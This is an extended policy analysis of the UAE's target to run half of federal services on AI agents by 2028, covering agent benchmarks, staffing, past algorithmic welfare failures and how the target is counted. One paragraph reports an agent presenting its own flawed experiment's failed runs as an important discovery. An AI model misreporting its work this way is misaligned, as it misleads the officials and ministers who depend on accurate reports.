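Other measurements show AI agents improving rapidly, though they started well short of handling "any task". OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI can operate a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for the previous model. OpenAI says Astra can fill out online forms and update customer records, which is close to what many government clerks do. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports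 that on a harder test, built from real freelance projects, the best agent matched or beat a paid professional's work in 15.8% of cases, up from 2.5% when the test first appeared. Those projects include architecture and video animation, so the low score matters less for permits than it might seem.

Mollick (2026) came closest to agreeing with Daley. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, written after he had used the model before its release, he judged it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. "Most" is much weaker than "any", and Mollick still found areas where the model fell well behind people.

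Daley's "any" is probably too strong for computer work in general, but the government doesn't need the claim to hold that broadly. It could still be nearly right about much of the work in a licensing office. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on work that required judgement. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and now partly automates that step. Checking whether an application contains a valid passport is more like making a chart than planning research, which supports Haddad's advice to start with rule-based services.

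The results are less encouraging for another of Daley's ideas. He told The National that a string of agents could read the reports and consult the experts needed for a minister's policy brief, perhaps in 20 minutes instead of a day. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models. A minister could not easily spot that kind of mistake in a brief, and 20 minutes would leave little time for anyone else to catch it.

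Daley's two forecasts are also oddly far apart. He expects agents to manage any computer task within two years, yet he allowed up to a decade for a government concierge, which would mostly fill in forms. He most likely thinks the concierge will have to wait for governments to connect their systems and decide who may authorise what. If so, he could be optimistic about AI and still have considerable doubts about the UAE's deadline.

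### What happens to the staff

Nikhil D'Souza, general manager of the Dubai HR company Nathan & Nathan, expects agentic AI to change jobs more than it removes them. He told The National that employees may "supervise, validate and collaborate with AI systems" instead of doing routine administration, and that judgement and relationships with people will become more valuable. Khandeparkar told Ibrahim that the people who work in a system are best placed to catch what an agent misses because they "know the edge cases".

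D'Souza and Daley disagree less than they seem to, because Daley is talking about tasks and D'Souza about jobs. Mollick makes the same distinction when he notes that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. For example, a licensing officer whose agent reads all the documents still has to deal with an applicant whose papers contradict each other.

D'Souza's picture is attractive, but it fits Al Gergawi's goal of giving 80,000 employees the capacity of 800,000 only if most of the work needs no supervision. Suppose an officer handles 20 files in an eight-hour day, or 24 minutes each. A tenfold increase would give her 200 files and less than two and a half minutes for each, which is too little time to check them all properly. The government would have to let agents finish most files without review, accept a smaller gain in output, or hire more checkers.

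A second agent could check the first one's work, but it might miss the same errors. GPT-6 Astra did not detect the flaw in its own experiment, and a checker built on the same model could easily miss it too. Khandeparkar's point leads to another problem, which would take longer to appear. Officials learn to deal with unusual cases by handling thousands of ordinary ones, so a new recruit who only ever supervises an agent may not gain the experience she needs to supervise it well.

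Surveys suggest that many employees in the Middle East are willing to learn AI skills. Ibrahim cites figures from the consultancy Mercer showing that 64% would give up a 10% pay rise for the chance to build AI and digital skills, and 80% trust their employer to retrain them if their roles change. The figures cover the whole region, though, and federal employees in the UAE may feel differently now that the government has tied AI training to their promotions.

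Official statements offer reassurance about jobs but no forecast of how many will remain. In her January essay, Al Roumi called it a myth that AI will replace people, and argued that human judgement becomes more important in government as systems become more intelligent. Her view carries weight because she also chairs the federal human resources authority, but she wrote before the government set its target and did not promise to keep any particular number of posts. In November she spoke again, in Ata's report on the training partnerships, about preparing the workforce for future needs. The report gives no figure for the jobs the government expects to cut, keep or create. Gulf News's summary of the Cabinet's new strategy for agentic AI includes a target for training all 80,000 employees, but none for how many the government will employ afterwards.

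The best local evidence to fill this gap would come from Abu Dhabi, where TAMM is said to save 5.5 million working hours a year, equal to the full-time work of about 3,000 people. Some staff may have moved to more useful jobs, as D'Souza would hope, or the emirate may have hired fewer clerks. Ghaith doesn't report what became of the time.

### Learning from an ambitious timetable

The National's editorial concedes that the two-year timetable is "ambitious", but says it will be an opportunity "to see what works and what doesn't". This is probably the best defence of the deadline, because some problems will show up only when real applicants use the systems, and a government that waits for perfect systems won't find them. Raymond Khoury of the consultancy Arthur D Little was more cautious. He told The National that he would give agents certain tasks first and leave others mainly to people, with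 legal guidelines and strong cybersecurity in place.

The government would first need to know how each service performs now. The November strategy aims to cut the time that government operations take by at least half and to improve the "quality and accuracy" of government outputs by 90%. The time target is measurable if each authority records its current times before it introduces an agent. The accuracy target is harder to interpret. It makes sense as a 90% cut in errors, which would reduce an error rate of 5% to 0.5%, but not as a 90% rise in accuracy, because a service that already gets 95% of cases right would go past 100%. Officials could check the cut in errors only if they knew the original error rate.

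They would also need a fair comparison. If permits are issued faster in 2027, the cause might be an agent, a simpler form or a drop in applications. Mira's phased introduction makes it easier to tell, since comparable services will run with and without it for some months. An authority could measure both groups, including the slowest tenth of cases and the share of refusals that officials later reverse. It would have to do so soon, because the government wants every service on Mira by the end of 2027.

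The hardest requirement to meet is that someone must be willing to report a failure and switch the agent off. Ministers and directors general have little reason to do so while the government judges them partly on how fast they adopt the technology, and every agent they withdraw would take them further from 50%. The editorial predicts that the experiment will lead to faster and smarter services, but it doesn't mention this problem or discuss what the government should do with an agent that doesn't work.

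On TAMM, a resident can report a broken streetlight by sending the government a photo, and the responsible authority can't close the request until she confirms that the light works, Al Askar told Axios. A similar rule for federal AI agents would let the applicant decide whether a case had been completed, rather than the authority that wants credit for the agent.

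## The case against: a reckless plan with known precedents

Gabriela Ramos and Emilija Stojmenova Duh published the sharpest criticism of the two-year target in late April, days after the announcement. Ramos oversaw the development of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister of digital transformation, teaches electrical engineering in Ljubljana. *Beware of Government by AI*, their commentary for Project Syndicate, calls the plan "reckless". The Taipei Times reprinted it on 7 May. They wrote it before the government released its four agents, so they were criticising the April target and its wording. Unlike Knutsson, who raised similar worries on Fox News, they cite actual cases, with four systems in the Netherlands, Australia, Arkansas and Idaho.

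The critics' first concern is scale. An agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, while a caseworker's mistake harms one person. All four precedents involved one system in one agency, and the UAE wants agents in half of its government. The critics also expect agents' errors to be harder to trace, because each decision builds on the last and nobody can work out which step went wrong by the time somebody is harmed. Suppliers may make this worse by keeping parts of the system secret. People then have to prove their innocence, when the state ought to justify its actions, and those with little time, money or knowledge of the language will find that hardest. The critics think the government has made all this more likely by judging ministries on speed of adoption, a measure they call "a vendor's metric".

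Ramos and Stojmenova Duh illustrate the argument with three invented people: a single mother whose childcare benefit stops after an agent flags her bank activity, a migrant worker who loses his residency because the system can't read his employer's filings, and a widow whose pension stops because two databases disagree. They write that these "are not hypotheticals", by which they must mean that the pattern is real. The migrant worker's case is the closest to the UAE's plans, because residency is among the first services due on Mira, the federal concierge, in March 2027.

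The critics are less careful with the government's words. They merge phrases from the Cabinet statement and Sheikh Mohammed's post into a single promise of an "executive partner" that decides "without human intervention", and leave out the milder wording about supporting decisions. But the word "decides" does appear in the post, so they did not invent the ambition they object to.

### A risk score in the Netherlands

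The Dutch tax authority used a "risk classification model" to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to contain errors. Amnesty International's Dutch question-and-answer sheet, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), describes the model as self-learning. Amnesty's report, *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), explains that such an algorithm can change how it works as it gains experience, without a programmer writing each change. Amnesty's researchers found that one of the model's categories was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" (DutchNews.nl, 2021). The authority also kept secret blacklists of people it suspected of fraud, some of them on unsubstantiated signals. Being on a blacklist raised a parent's risk score, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database.

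Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes how the Dutch tax administration falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud, most of them from low-income families. A parliamentary inquiry found institutional bias and concluded that officials had hidden information from parliament or misled it. In December 2021, the Dutch data protection regulator fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of data on dual nationality. The fine supports what Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write about nationality as a risk factor.

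However, they wrongly write that the system accused families "in 2021", which was the year Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) reports that one parent, Chermaine Leysner, received a demand in 2012 to repay allowances going back to 2008, and that the public learned of the algorithm in 2019. Their figure of roughly 35,000 families fits the "tens of thousands" in Amnesty's and Politico's accounts. They add that the state took more than 2,000 children into care.

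They also blame the software too much when they write that a self-learning system "wrongly accused" these families. The model produced a score, and officials treated a high score as grounds for punishment. Even Amnesty, which wrote a report about the model, calls it a small though important part of the scandal. If officials had used the score only to decide which files to read first, the model would still have discriminated, because foreign parents would have faced more checks. But a score alone could not have made anyone repay tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch case is therefore a warning even for governments that have an official make the final decision.

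The Dutch debate continued on 8 May 2026, when a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *Recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

### Robodebt and the averaged income

Australia's Robodebt scheme used only arithmetic to look for people on benefits who seemed to have reported too little income. They had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held a yearly total, so the Department of Human Services divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported (Information Age, 2023).

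Suppose a student works for half the tax year at A$2,000 a fortnight, then returns to university and claims a benefit. She has earned A$26,000 in 13 fortnights, and she correctly reports no income for the other 13. Averaging spreads the money over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each and to have concealed A$13,000 while on the benefit. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation that averaging assumes stable earnings all year, which is especially unlikely for students.

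Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh give similar figures, A$1.7 billion and 433,000 people, and recall that mothers testified about sons who killed themselves after receiving debt notices. They accurately quote Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, as calling the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The prime minister repeated her words when he released her report (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

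Robodebt strongly supports two of the critics' points. One bad rule harmed hundreds of thousands of people and left them to disprove debts the state had not properly established. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme notes that the department looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so someone who received a notice in 2016 might have needed payslips from six years earlier.

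Robodebt does not support the critics' point about opacity. Its rule was fixed and learned nothing, and anyone with a calculator could have found the flaw. *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* (Schneider, 2023) reports the inquiry's finding that the scheme was known from the beginning to be inconsistent with social security law, so some people in government evidently knew about the legal problem. More transparency would not have helped much, because officials were prepared to run a system they could see was wrong.

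An agent would repeat Robodebt's error, probably faster, if the same department told it to average incomes. A defender of agents could still cite Robodebt in their favour, because an agent could do the tedious work that the department avoided by averaging. It could request the payslips for each fortnight and compare them with the income reported for that fortnight.

### Home care in Arkansas

Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled and elderly people at home. For about 17 years, Arkansas state nurses used their professional judgement to decide how many hours of care each person needed. In 2016 the state replaced that judgement with a formula. According to *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Kemp, 2017), a ruling by the state's chief justice, the formula used the answers to 286 questions to place each person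 in one of 23 tiers, each with a set number of hours, from 6 to 81 a week. Nurses could not move anyone to another tier, even if they thought the result was wrong.

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and lives alone, had received eight hours of help a day. After an assessor typed her answers into a computer, she got about four. Dobbs recalled in The Guardian's *What happened when a ‘wildly irrational’ algorithm made crucial healthcare decisions* (2021) that when she protested, the assessor replied, "that's what the computer is showing me".

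Some of the cuts were mistakes. The company that installed the tool had not properly accounted for diabetes and cerebral palsy, an error that reduced the hours of hundreds of people, according to The Markup (2020). Assessors also made errors. One recorded that a double amputee had no mobility problem because he could get around in a wheelchair.

By 1 May 2016, 47% of the people on the programme had lost hours and 43% had gained them, according to the plaintiffs' figures, which Kemp quotes in his ruling. The programme served about 8,800 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018), so roughly 4,000 lost hours. TechTonic Justice's *Medicaid Home-Based Care* (2025) gives the same number. Seven of those who needed the most care told the state courts that they had gone without food, stayed in soiled clothes or missed treatment, and Kemp's court agreed that they had suffered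 irreparable harm.

Accounts of the Arkansas case tend to overstate the harm. *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) says the programme harmed nearly half of the state's Medicaid recipients, a far larger group than the people receiving home care. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020), a careful report, gives an average cut of 43% as though it applied to everyone, but the seven plaintiffs alleged that figure only for themselves. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that Arkansas and Idaho cut care by 20% to 50% "overnight" for people with cerebral palsy, quadriplegia and multiple sclerosis. TechTonic Justice gives that range and those three conditions for Arkansas alone, where the cuts came as each person's reassessment fell due. None of the three accounts mentions the people who gained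 hours.

### Who called the system "wildly irrational"?

*Watch out for AI government*, a Project Syndicate commentary by Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, says that nobody could fully explain the Arkansas system, "not even its creators". It also says this led a federal court to describe the system as "wildly irrational", but the phrase comes from Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who sued the state. He told The Guardian that the algorithm was "to our eyes, pretty wildly irrational". A Moldovan site's version of the commentary contains the same mistake.

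The federal court's decisions were much narrower. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas declined in July to stop the state from using its assessment tool. After a trial that autumn, the judge rejected the claim that the state lacked clear standards for its decisions. But he ruled for the plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, because the state could not reduce her care until it had sent her a notice explaining why. Davis reported in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* that Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, died 11 days after the ruling at 90.

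A state judge stopped the system in May 2018 because the agency had not told the public what it was changing. The official notice in 2015 covered a merger of programmes and a pay rise for carers but not the new method, and a letter to recipients said that only the name of their services would change. The judge lifted his ban after the agency issued a new rule through the proper procedure, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). Brown and colleagues credit the state legislature, under public pressure, with forcing the agency to abandon the system. TechTonic Justice later reported that the simpler replacement found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care.

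The claim about the creators doesn't fit Arkansas either. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who designed the algorithm, told The Guardian that it divided whatever money the state provided as evenly as possible, and did not calculate how much care people needed. De Liban found that nobody on Arkansas's staff could explain the system, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). That is a more useful warning for the UAE, because a ministry can buy software that its designer understands and still be unable to tell an applicant why she got her result.

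### Idaho's secret formula

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh may have been thinking of a system used by the state of Idaho. Eppink (2023), a lawyer for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over it, told the US Senate that the system produced results that "even those who created it could not explain".

Idaho had built a tool that set a yearly care budget for adults with developmental disabilities. The software started from a base amount, then added or subtracted a sum for each answer on an assessment form. One woman's budget started at $24,476.75, and the software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, among other adjustments. Her example comes from *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho ruling that exposed how badly the state had built the tool. Officials had started with 3,512 records of past participants, but errors and gaps left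 only 733 usable. One rejected record listed a $24 million budget for one person. Officials estimated that the finished tool would give 10% to 15% of people too little, but they never checked how many people it underfunded.

According to Brown and colleagues, the budget of one participant, Larkin Seiler, fell from $52,000 in 2007 to $28,000 in 2012, and the class action included more than 4,000 people. The ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group that took the state to court, says the state refused to disclose its formula and called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets".

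People who wanted to appeal had to show that they needed more money for their "health and safety", a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined. Most could not manage an appeal on their own, and 859 of them had no guardian and did not live with a close relative. A lawyer asked a senior official how the department made sure such people could appeal if nobody volunteered to help. "I'm not aware that we do anything," she answered. This exchange supports what Ramos and Stojmenova Duh say about the burden of proof better than anything they quote.

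In March 2016 the judge, Lynn Winmill, held that the tool was so unreliable that it violated the constitutional right to due process. He ordered Idaho to improve the tool and test it regularly, although Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that courts "ordered a halt" to the systems in both states. He had frozen the cuts in an earlier order. The state still had no fair replacement in 2024, when the court appointed a special master to speed up the work, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

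### How far the cases apply to the UAE

None of the four systems was an agent, and only the Dutch one learned from experience. They are good evidence of what happens when a government automates decisions and doesn't check them, but much weaker evidence of the danger that Ramos and Stojmenova Duh see specifically in agents, which is that people won't be able to see what caused a chain of decisions. The public couldn't understand Idaho's formula because the state kept it secret, and a court could order the state to disclose it.

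Agents may still be harder to explain. A language model can answer the same question differently on different days, and the reason it gives may have little to do with how it reached the answer. Under the August design guide, an agent is to hand over a record of its steps, which would help an official find where things went wrong, though not necessarily why. The worry is therefore plausible because of how language models work, not because of the precedents.

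All four governments were also cutting benefits or taking money back. The agents launched in May mostly help staff, and a poor answer at a service desk does far less harm than losing a carer. Only the tax auditing agent comes close to those cases, because an audit can end in a demand for money.

The difference in purpose also affects which errors a government will tolerate. A department that wants to save money has little reason to look for people it has underpaid. The UAE mainly wants speed, and an agent that approved every application would be extremely fast. A hurried federal authority could therefore make mistakes in applicants' favour as well as against them. That would be better for most applicants, but it could harm the public if, for example, an agent approved a food import it should have stopped at the border.

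The commentary is most convincing about scale. Brown and colleagues add an American case that Ramos and Stojmenova Duh could have used. In 2013 a system in Michigan made about 48,000 fraud accusations against people claiming unemployment benefit, five times as many as its predecessor, and a state review later found 93% of the fraud findings wrong. Half of the UAE's government would not run on one such system, and separate agents might make separate mistakes. But federal bodies will build their agents on a common platform, and under the Cabinet's data policy they will collect information once and share it. The widow in the commentary might benefit because two databases could no longer disagree about her, but if the shared record were wrong, every authority would make the same mistake about her.

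Defenders of automation can reply that human decisions were not fair either. Arkansas argued that leaving decisions to nurses invited favouritism, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, although recipients objected that the state had shown little evidence of it. A purely human alternative may not even exist, since machines have long helped run many American benefit programmes, as Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh also leave out an advantage of automation. If a formula ignores cerebral palsy, a programmer can correct it for everybody at once, whereas careless caseworkers have to be corrected one at a time.

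This is a good reply, but it holds only if someone finds the error. In Arkansas, lawyers discovered the missing conditions only after suing. In Idaho, people had to sue even to see the formula.

### Speed as a measure

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that the UAE evaluates ministries by "speed of adoption and mastery of AI". They omit "quality of implementation", which Sheikh Mohammed's post listed between those two. Their criticism still holds because the government did not define quality. A minister can count the services he has converted by December, but he can't show that he converted them well until someone decides what "well" means, so a sensible minister will focus on increasing the count.

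Speed matters to the public, and a deadline may be the only way to get a slow ministry to act. But the number of agents adopted doesn't measure how long applicants wait. A ministry could adopt agents everywhere without shortening the wait, or shorten it by abolishing a pointless form.

Commentators overlook how quickly governments find and correct their mistakes, which both governments in the precedents were slow to do. Robodebt started quickly, going from budget proposal to operation within 2015, and it began with a pilot. The pilot did not prevent the harm, presumably because nobody used it to check whether the debts were real, and the scheme then ran for four years. Dutch parents were receiving repayment demands seven years before the public heard about the algorithm. The UAE could measure ministries by how long they take to find and correct a wrong decision. Ministers who hurried to meet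 that measure would be doing what Ramos and Stojmenova Duh want.

### Agents that help officials decide

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh want the UAE to keep pursuing AI, and think it has the money, talent and stability to set a global standard by "augmenting, rather than replacing, human decision-making". Four weeks after the announcement, the government launched four agents that, at least as described, mostly fit this approach. Someone who accepts their argument could approve of the customer happiness agent and still object to the promise of a government in which AI "decides".

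Their alternative needs more detail, though, because people worked in all the systems they condemn. Dutch officials saw the risk score and could have asked questions before they punished anyone. The Arkansas assessor met Tammy Dobbs in person but was not allowed to change the result. Fries says he recommended giving staff some discretion to adjust the results, and either exempting existing recipients or changing their hours gradually. The state ignored him, and he called what it did "really stupid".

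An official can improve on a machine's decision only if she has the authority to overrule it and enough time to read the file. Idaho once had such a review for budgets set by software, but the state abolished it and kept the software. Before that, staff had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. People whose budgets looked wrong were presumably the most likely to ask for a review, so this isn't the software's overall error rate, but it does show that reviewers found budgets that needed correcting.

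## Whether half of government can run on AI agents in two years

Supporters and critics of the April target mostly assume that the government can meet it, and argue about whether that would be good. Computer Weekly quoted two technology specialists on the target who were more interested in whether it can be done. Manish Ranjan, who studies software and cloud computing at the research firm IDC, thinks success depends on ministries redesigning how they work. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, thinks 50% is achievable under a generous definition of what counts.

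### Computing capacity and old procedures

Ranjan thinks the UAE already has most of the computing capacity it needs. Local and regional companies run mature cloud services there, including "sovereign" ones that keep data under national control, and he says few other governments are in the same position. But Roushdy thinks a shortage of sovereign computing for AI could slow the plan, particularly for sensitive work.

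The Cabinet's new strategy for agentic AI made Roushdy's worry more relevant in November. Gokulan reported that, under the strategy, at least 90% of the government's agentic models and systems are to run within secure government infrastructure. This should help protect people's data, but it also means a ministry can't use just any commercial data centre with spare capacity. Gokulan gives no figure for how much secure capacity the government has or will need.

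Ranjan, though, says "workflow, policy and process redesign is the hardest part" and expects it to take several years in a federal government. Two authorities handling the trader's import permit, for example, might both need proof of her business address. One accepts an entry in a federal register, while the other requires a stamped certificate less than three months old. An agent could fetch the register entry in a second, but the other authority would have to reject it until somebody changed the rule. Even with a better AI model, that might take a new regulation, a shared address format and an agreement on who is responsible if the register is wrong.

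A defender of the timetable could reply that recent models make some of the redesign unnecessary. An agent could log in to five old systems and copy information between them, as a clerk does, so nobody would have to rebuild the systems first. This could save a lot of technical work, but the agent would still need the stamped certificate.

The Middle East branch of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank, held a closed-door discussion of AI in government services. According to ORF Middle East, the participants, whom it does not name, thought people often mistake agentic AI for a single technology that a government can install. They described it as a way of connecting data and decisions that now sit in separate departments. Many services still run in isolation, so in their view authorities have to connect their systems before agents can work well. They expected the UAE's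 federal structure to make this harder, because rules differ between jurisdictions and sometimes within a single emirate.

The participants also wanted laws and regulations in place before any large-scale deployment. This is sensible, but it would use up part of the two years. The government had begun some relevant legal work by the summer. Emarat Al Youm reported that on 1 July the Ministerial Council for AI and Development, which Sheikh Mansour chairs, discussed amendments to reorganise the residency and visa system, government services and government human resources. The newspaper does not connect the amendments to the AI project, though agents will need clear rules in all three areas.

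Even if the full redesign takes six years, the government could still reach half of its services in two by starting with the easier half. The roundtable participants would begin with widely used services in which a mistake does little harm, such as licence renewals, parking and permit applications. Roushdy likewise expects the best results in "high-volume, low-complexity" services. Whether this approach would reach 50% depends on what the government counts.

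### An example with 100 services

A hypothetical government has 100 services that receive 1,000,000 requests a year. The ten busiest receive 800,000 of them, and the other 90 share the remaining 200,000 equally, about 2,222 each. Every request takes eight steps, from finding the right form to issuing the decision, and each step takes the same amount of work.

If the government puts agents in the ten busiest services, it covers 80% of requests but only 10% of services. If it instead puts them in fifty of the quieter services, it meets a target of half of all services but covers only about 111,000 requests, or 11%.

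The agents may also do only part of the work on each request. If they handle two of the eight steps in the ten busiest services, perhaps checking documents and sending updates, they do a quarter of the work on 80% of requests, or 20% of all the work.

| Where the agents are | Steps they do | Share of services | Share of requests | Share of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten busiest services | 8 of 8 | 10% | 80% | 80% |
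| Ten busiest services | 5 of 8 | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| Ten busiest services | 2 of 8 | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| Fifty quieter services | 8 of 8 | 50% | 11% | 11% |
| Fifty quieter services | 2 of 8 | 50% | 11% | 3% |
| All 100 services | 2 of 8 | 100% | 100% | 25% |

In practice, one request may take a minute and another a month. But counting services will still give a very different result from counting requests wherever a few services receive most of the requests. A minister who wanted a high count of services would start with those that are easiest to convert, even if hardly anyone uses them.

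The total number of services can change too. Suppose agents work in 30 of 100 services, and the government then merges the 70 services without agents into 30. Agents now work in 30 of 60 services, so the percentage has risen from 30% to 50% with no new agents. Merging services may be good for the public, but the percentage is hard to interpret unless the government fixes the list of services at the start.

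Operations are even harder to count. Every federal body processes its employees' leave requests, for example. If 50 bodies adopt the same agent for this, the government could count that as one converted operation or 50.

### How the government might count

Roushdy said that 50% is achievable if it means "AI-assisted or AI-enabled" services. Later descriptions of the target differ on whether it means that. The UAE Government (2026) says on its web page about agentic AI, dated 2 September, that its framework "mandates the use of Agentic AI" in half of sectors, services and operations. Read literally, that would include a service in which an agent did one step out of eight. In November Ata described a move to models "supported by Agentic AI", which is close to "AI-assisted", and the subheading of Saseendran's article that month uses the phrase "AI-enabled services". But Omar Al Olama, the AI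 minister, set a higher standard in October when he spoke of AI agents delivering half of federal services, as Emarat Al Youm reported.

These phrases come partly from journalists and translators, so they are not proof that officials have gradually weakened the target. But in 2028 the government could use any of them to argue that it had succeeded.

The government probably knows roughly how many services, operations and tasks it has. According to Al Bayan's account of a council meeting on 9 September, it listed and assessed them during the project's first phase and decided which should have priority. But Al Bayan gives no totals, and neither do the accounts of the council's July and October meetings or the government's web page. None of these sources gives a rule for how much of a service an agent must handle before the service counts. In May the Cabinet let federal bodies choose their own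 indicators, so without a common rule each could count in its own way.

These sources also don't say what share of government already used agentic AI in April 2026. At least some of it did, because Al Gergawi said in May that his own ministry already ran around 140 agentic assistants. Under a loose definition, some services might have counted toward the target before the government announced it.

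The government could resolve much of this by publishing a dated list of services and operations and a rule for counting them. That would also help other Gulf states. Ranjan expects them to feel pressure to match the UAE, and they may copy the 50% target without knowing what it measures.

### Preparations from June to November

Most of the government's public work on the project after the May launch was preparation. In June, more than 300 officials and specialists from over 50 ministries and federal bodies attended a workshop on using agentic AI in services and internal operations, according to Aletihad.

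The August workshop covered the government's "strategic" work, such as policymaking, forecasting and measuring performance. Organisers presented priorities for the timetable and a way of classifying tasks, and Huda Al Hashimi, the deputy minister for strategic affairs, called it the operational start of deploying AI models, according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*. In early September the government went further by introducing an AI adviser for the Cabinet. Al Amir (2026), in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, presents the adviser as a way to make decisions faster and more accurate. These projects may be useful, but they are very different from the simple, busy services that Roushdy and the roundtable participants would start with. They also make it harder to say what 50% would mean, since policymaking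 is hard to divide into units and count.

FedAI is more directly relevant to the target because, as Faisal explains, a shared platform spares each federal body from building its own system. If one authority makes a good agent for checking documents, others could adopt it quickly and cheaply. This would help with part of the fragmentation that Roushdy worries about, but it would not clean up the records in each authority's old databases. An agent that worked well in one ministry could still fail in another with poor records.

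The Cabinet approved the FedAI platform on 25 November, prompting headlines such as The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026), but work on it had started earlier. The council reviewed the creation of FedAI, among other projects, in September. By 13 October it was discussing the results of connecting ministries and federal bodies to the platform, along with a plan to launch AI assistants in stages, according to Al Bayan. The report leaves out how many bodies had connected, what the connection allowed them to do and when each stage would begin. Later that month, the government also opened a laboratory where ministries can develop services that use agentic AI, Emarat Al Youm reported.

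On 27 November Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, a deputy prime minister and the crown prince of Dubai, announced the first 17 technology partners for FedAI. Faisal names five of them: Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and the UAE company Arabic.AI. Microsoft, Oracle and Google Cloud are also among the nine companies that agreed to train federal staff, so the two groups total fewer than 26 companies. The partnerships should give ministries a good choice of models and tools, but they don't show that any ministry has built a working service with them. Gokulan, reporting on the announcement, doesn't say how many agents are in operation.

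By November the government had spent seven of its 24 months, mainly on training, inventories and shared technology. Ranjan would probably approve of this order, since he thinks such preparation will decide whether the plan succeeds. But a project behind schedule could look much the same from outside. Telling them apart would require knowing how many services the government had meant to convert by that point.

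### The Finance Ministry's call centre

One federal body, the UAE Ministry of Finance, has published detailed performance figures. *Ministry of Finance Integrates Generative AI into Call Centre* (2026), a press release from 23 July, covers the first half of the year. The call centre resolved 97.11% of enquiries at first contact, against a target of 90%. Waiting times averaged 8 seconds, against a target of 20, and calls averaged 4 minutes 35 seconds, against a target of 5 minutes. Callers gave up on 1.88% of calls, against a limit of 5%. The ministry attributes these results to generative AI.

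The ministry's results are good, but they don't show how much the AI helped. The ministry says that it reduced waiting times and that customer satisfaction rose, but it compares all its figures with targets, not earlier results. The AI made almost no difference to callers if they waited 9 seconds in 2025, but it may have made a large one if they waited a minute. The ministry also beat all of its targets, several by a wide margin, so the targets may have been easy.

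Even with figures for 2025, the average call length could mislead. A chatbot that answers the simple questions leaves the difficult ones for staff, so the average could rise while the service improved. The ministry could account for this by publishing the number and type of enquiries for the same months of each year.

The tools are also not very agentic, since none of them, as described, plans and carries out a series of steps. One assesses callers' mood from their tone and language, another transcribes calls and suggests improvements to staff, and a virtual assistant answers questions using the ministry's documents. The results aren't evidence about the customer happiness agent, which the press release doesn't mention and which launched on 20 May, less than six weeks before the half-year ended. The call centre would still qualify as "AI-assisted" under Roushdy's definition, and a government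 that adopted his wording could count many similar services without converting any to agentic AI.

### Has the deadline moved?

In October and November, officials still described the target as two years away. Taken literally, that would move the deadline from 23 April 2028 to autumn 2028.

There is no sign that the government has formally changed the date. Gokulan's November article quotes Sheikh Hamdan's "within two years" but also traces the target to Sheikh Mohammed's announcement in April, and Ata treats it as an existing target. The government's September web page says "by 2028", which could mean before 1 January 2028 or by the end of that year. April 2028 is still the best reading, because it follows from the original announcement and nobody has withdrawn it.

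If the deadline moved to November 2028, the government would have 20 months instead of 13 to add services to Mira, the federal concierge, after it launches in March 2027.

### Mira and the easiest way to reach 50%

The government plans to have all its services on Mira by the end of 2027, almost four months before the April deadline. If a service counts as soon as people can use it through an AI agent, the government would reach 100% of services when it needs only 50%, so Mira could fall well behind schedule and the government would still meet this part of the target. The government is also putting substantial effort into its services. Al Gergawi said at the unveiling that more than 1,000 people were working to make them the best in the world, according to Saseendran.

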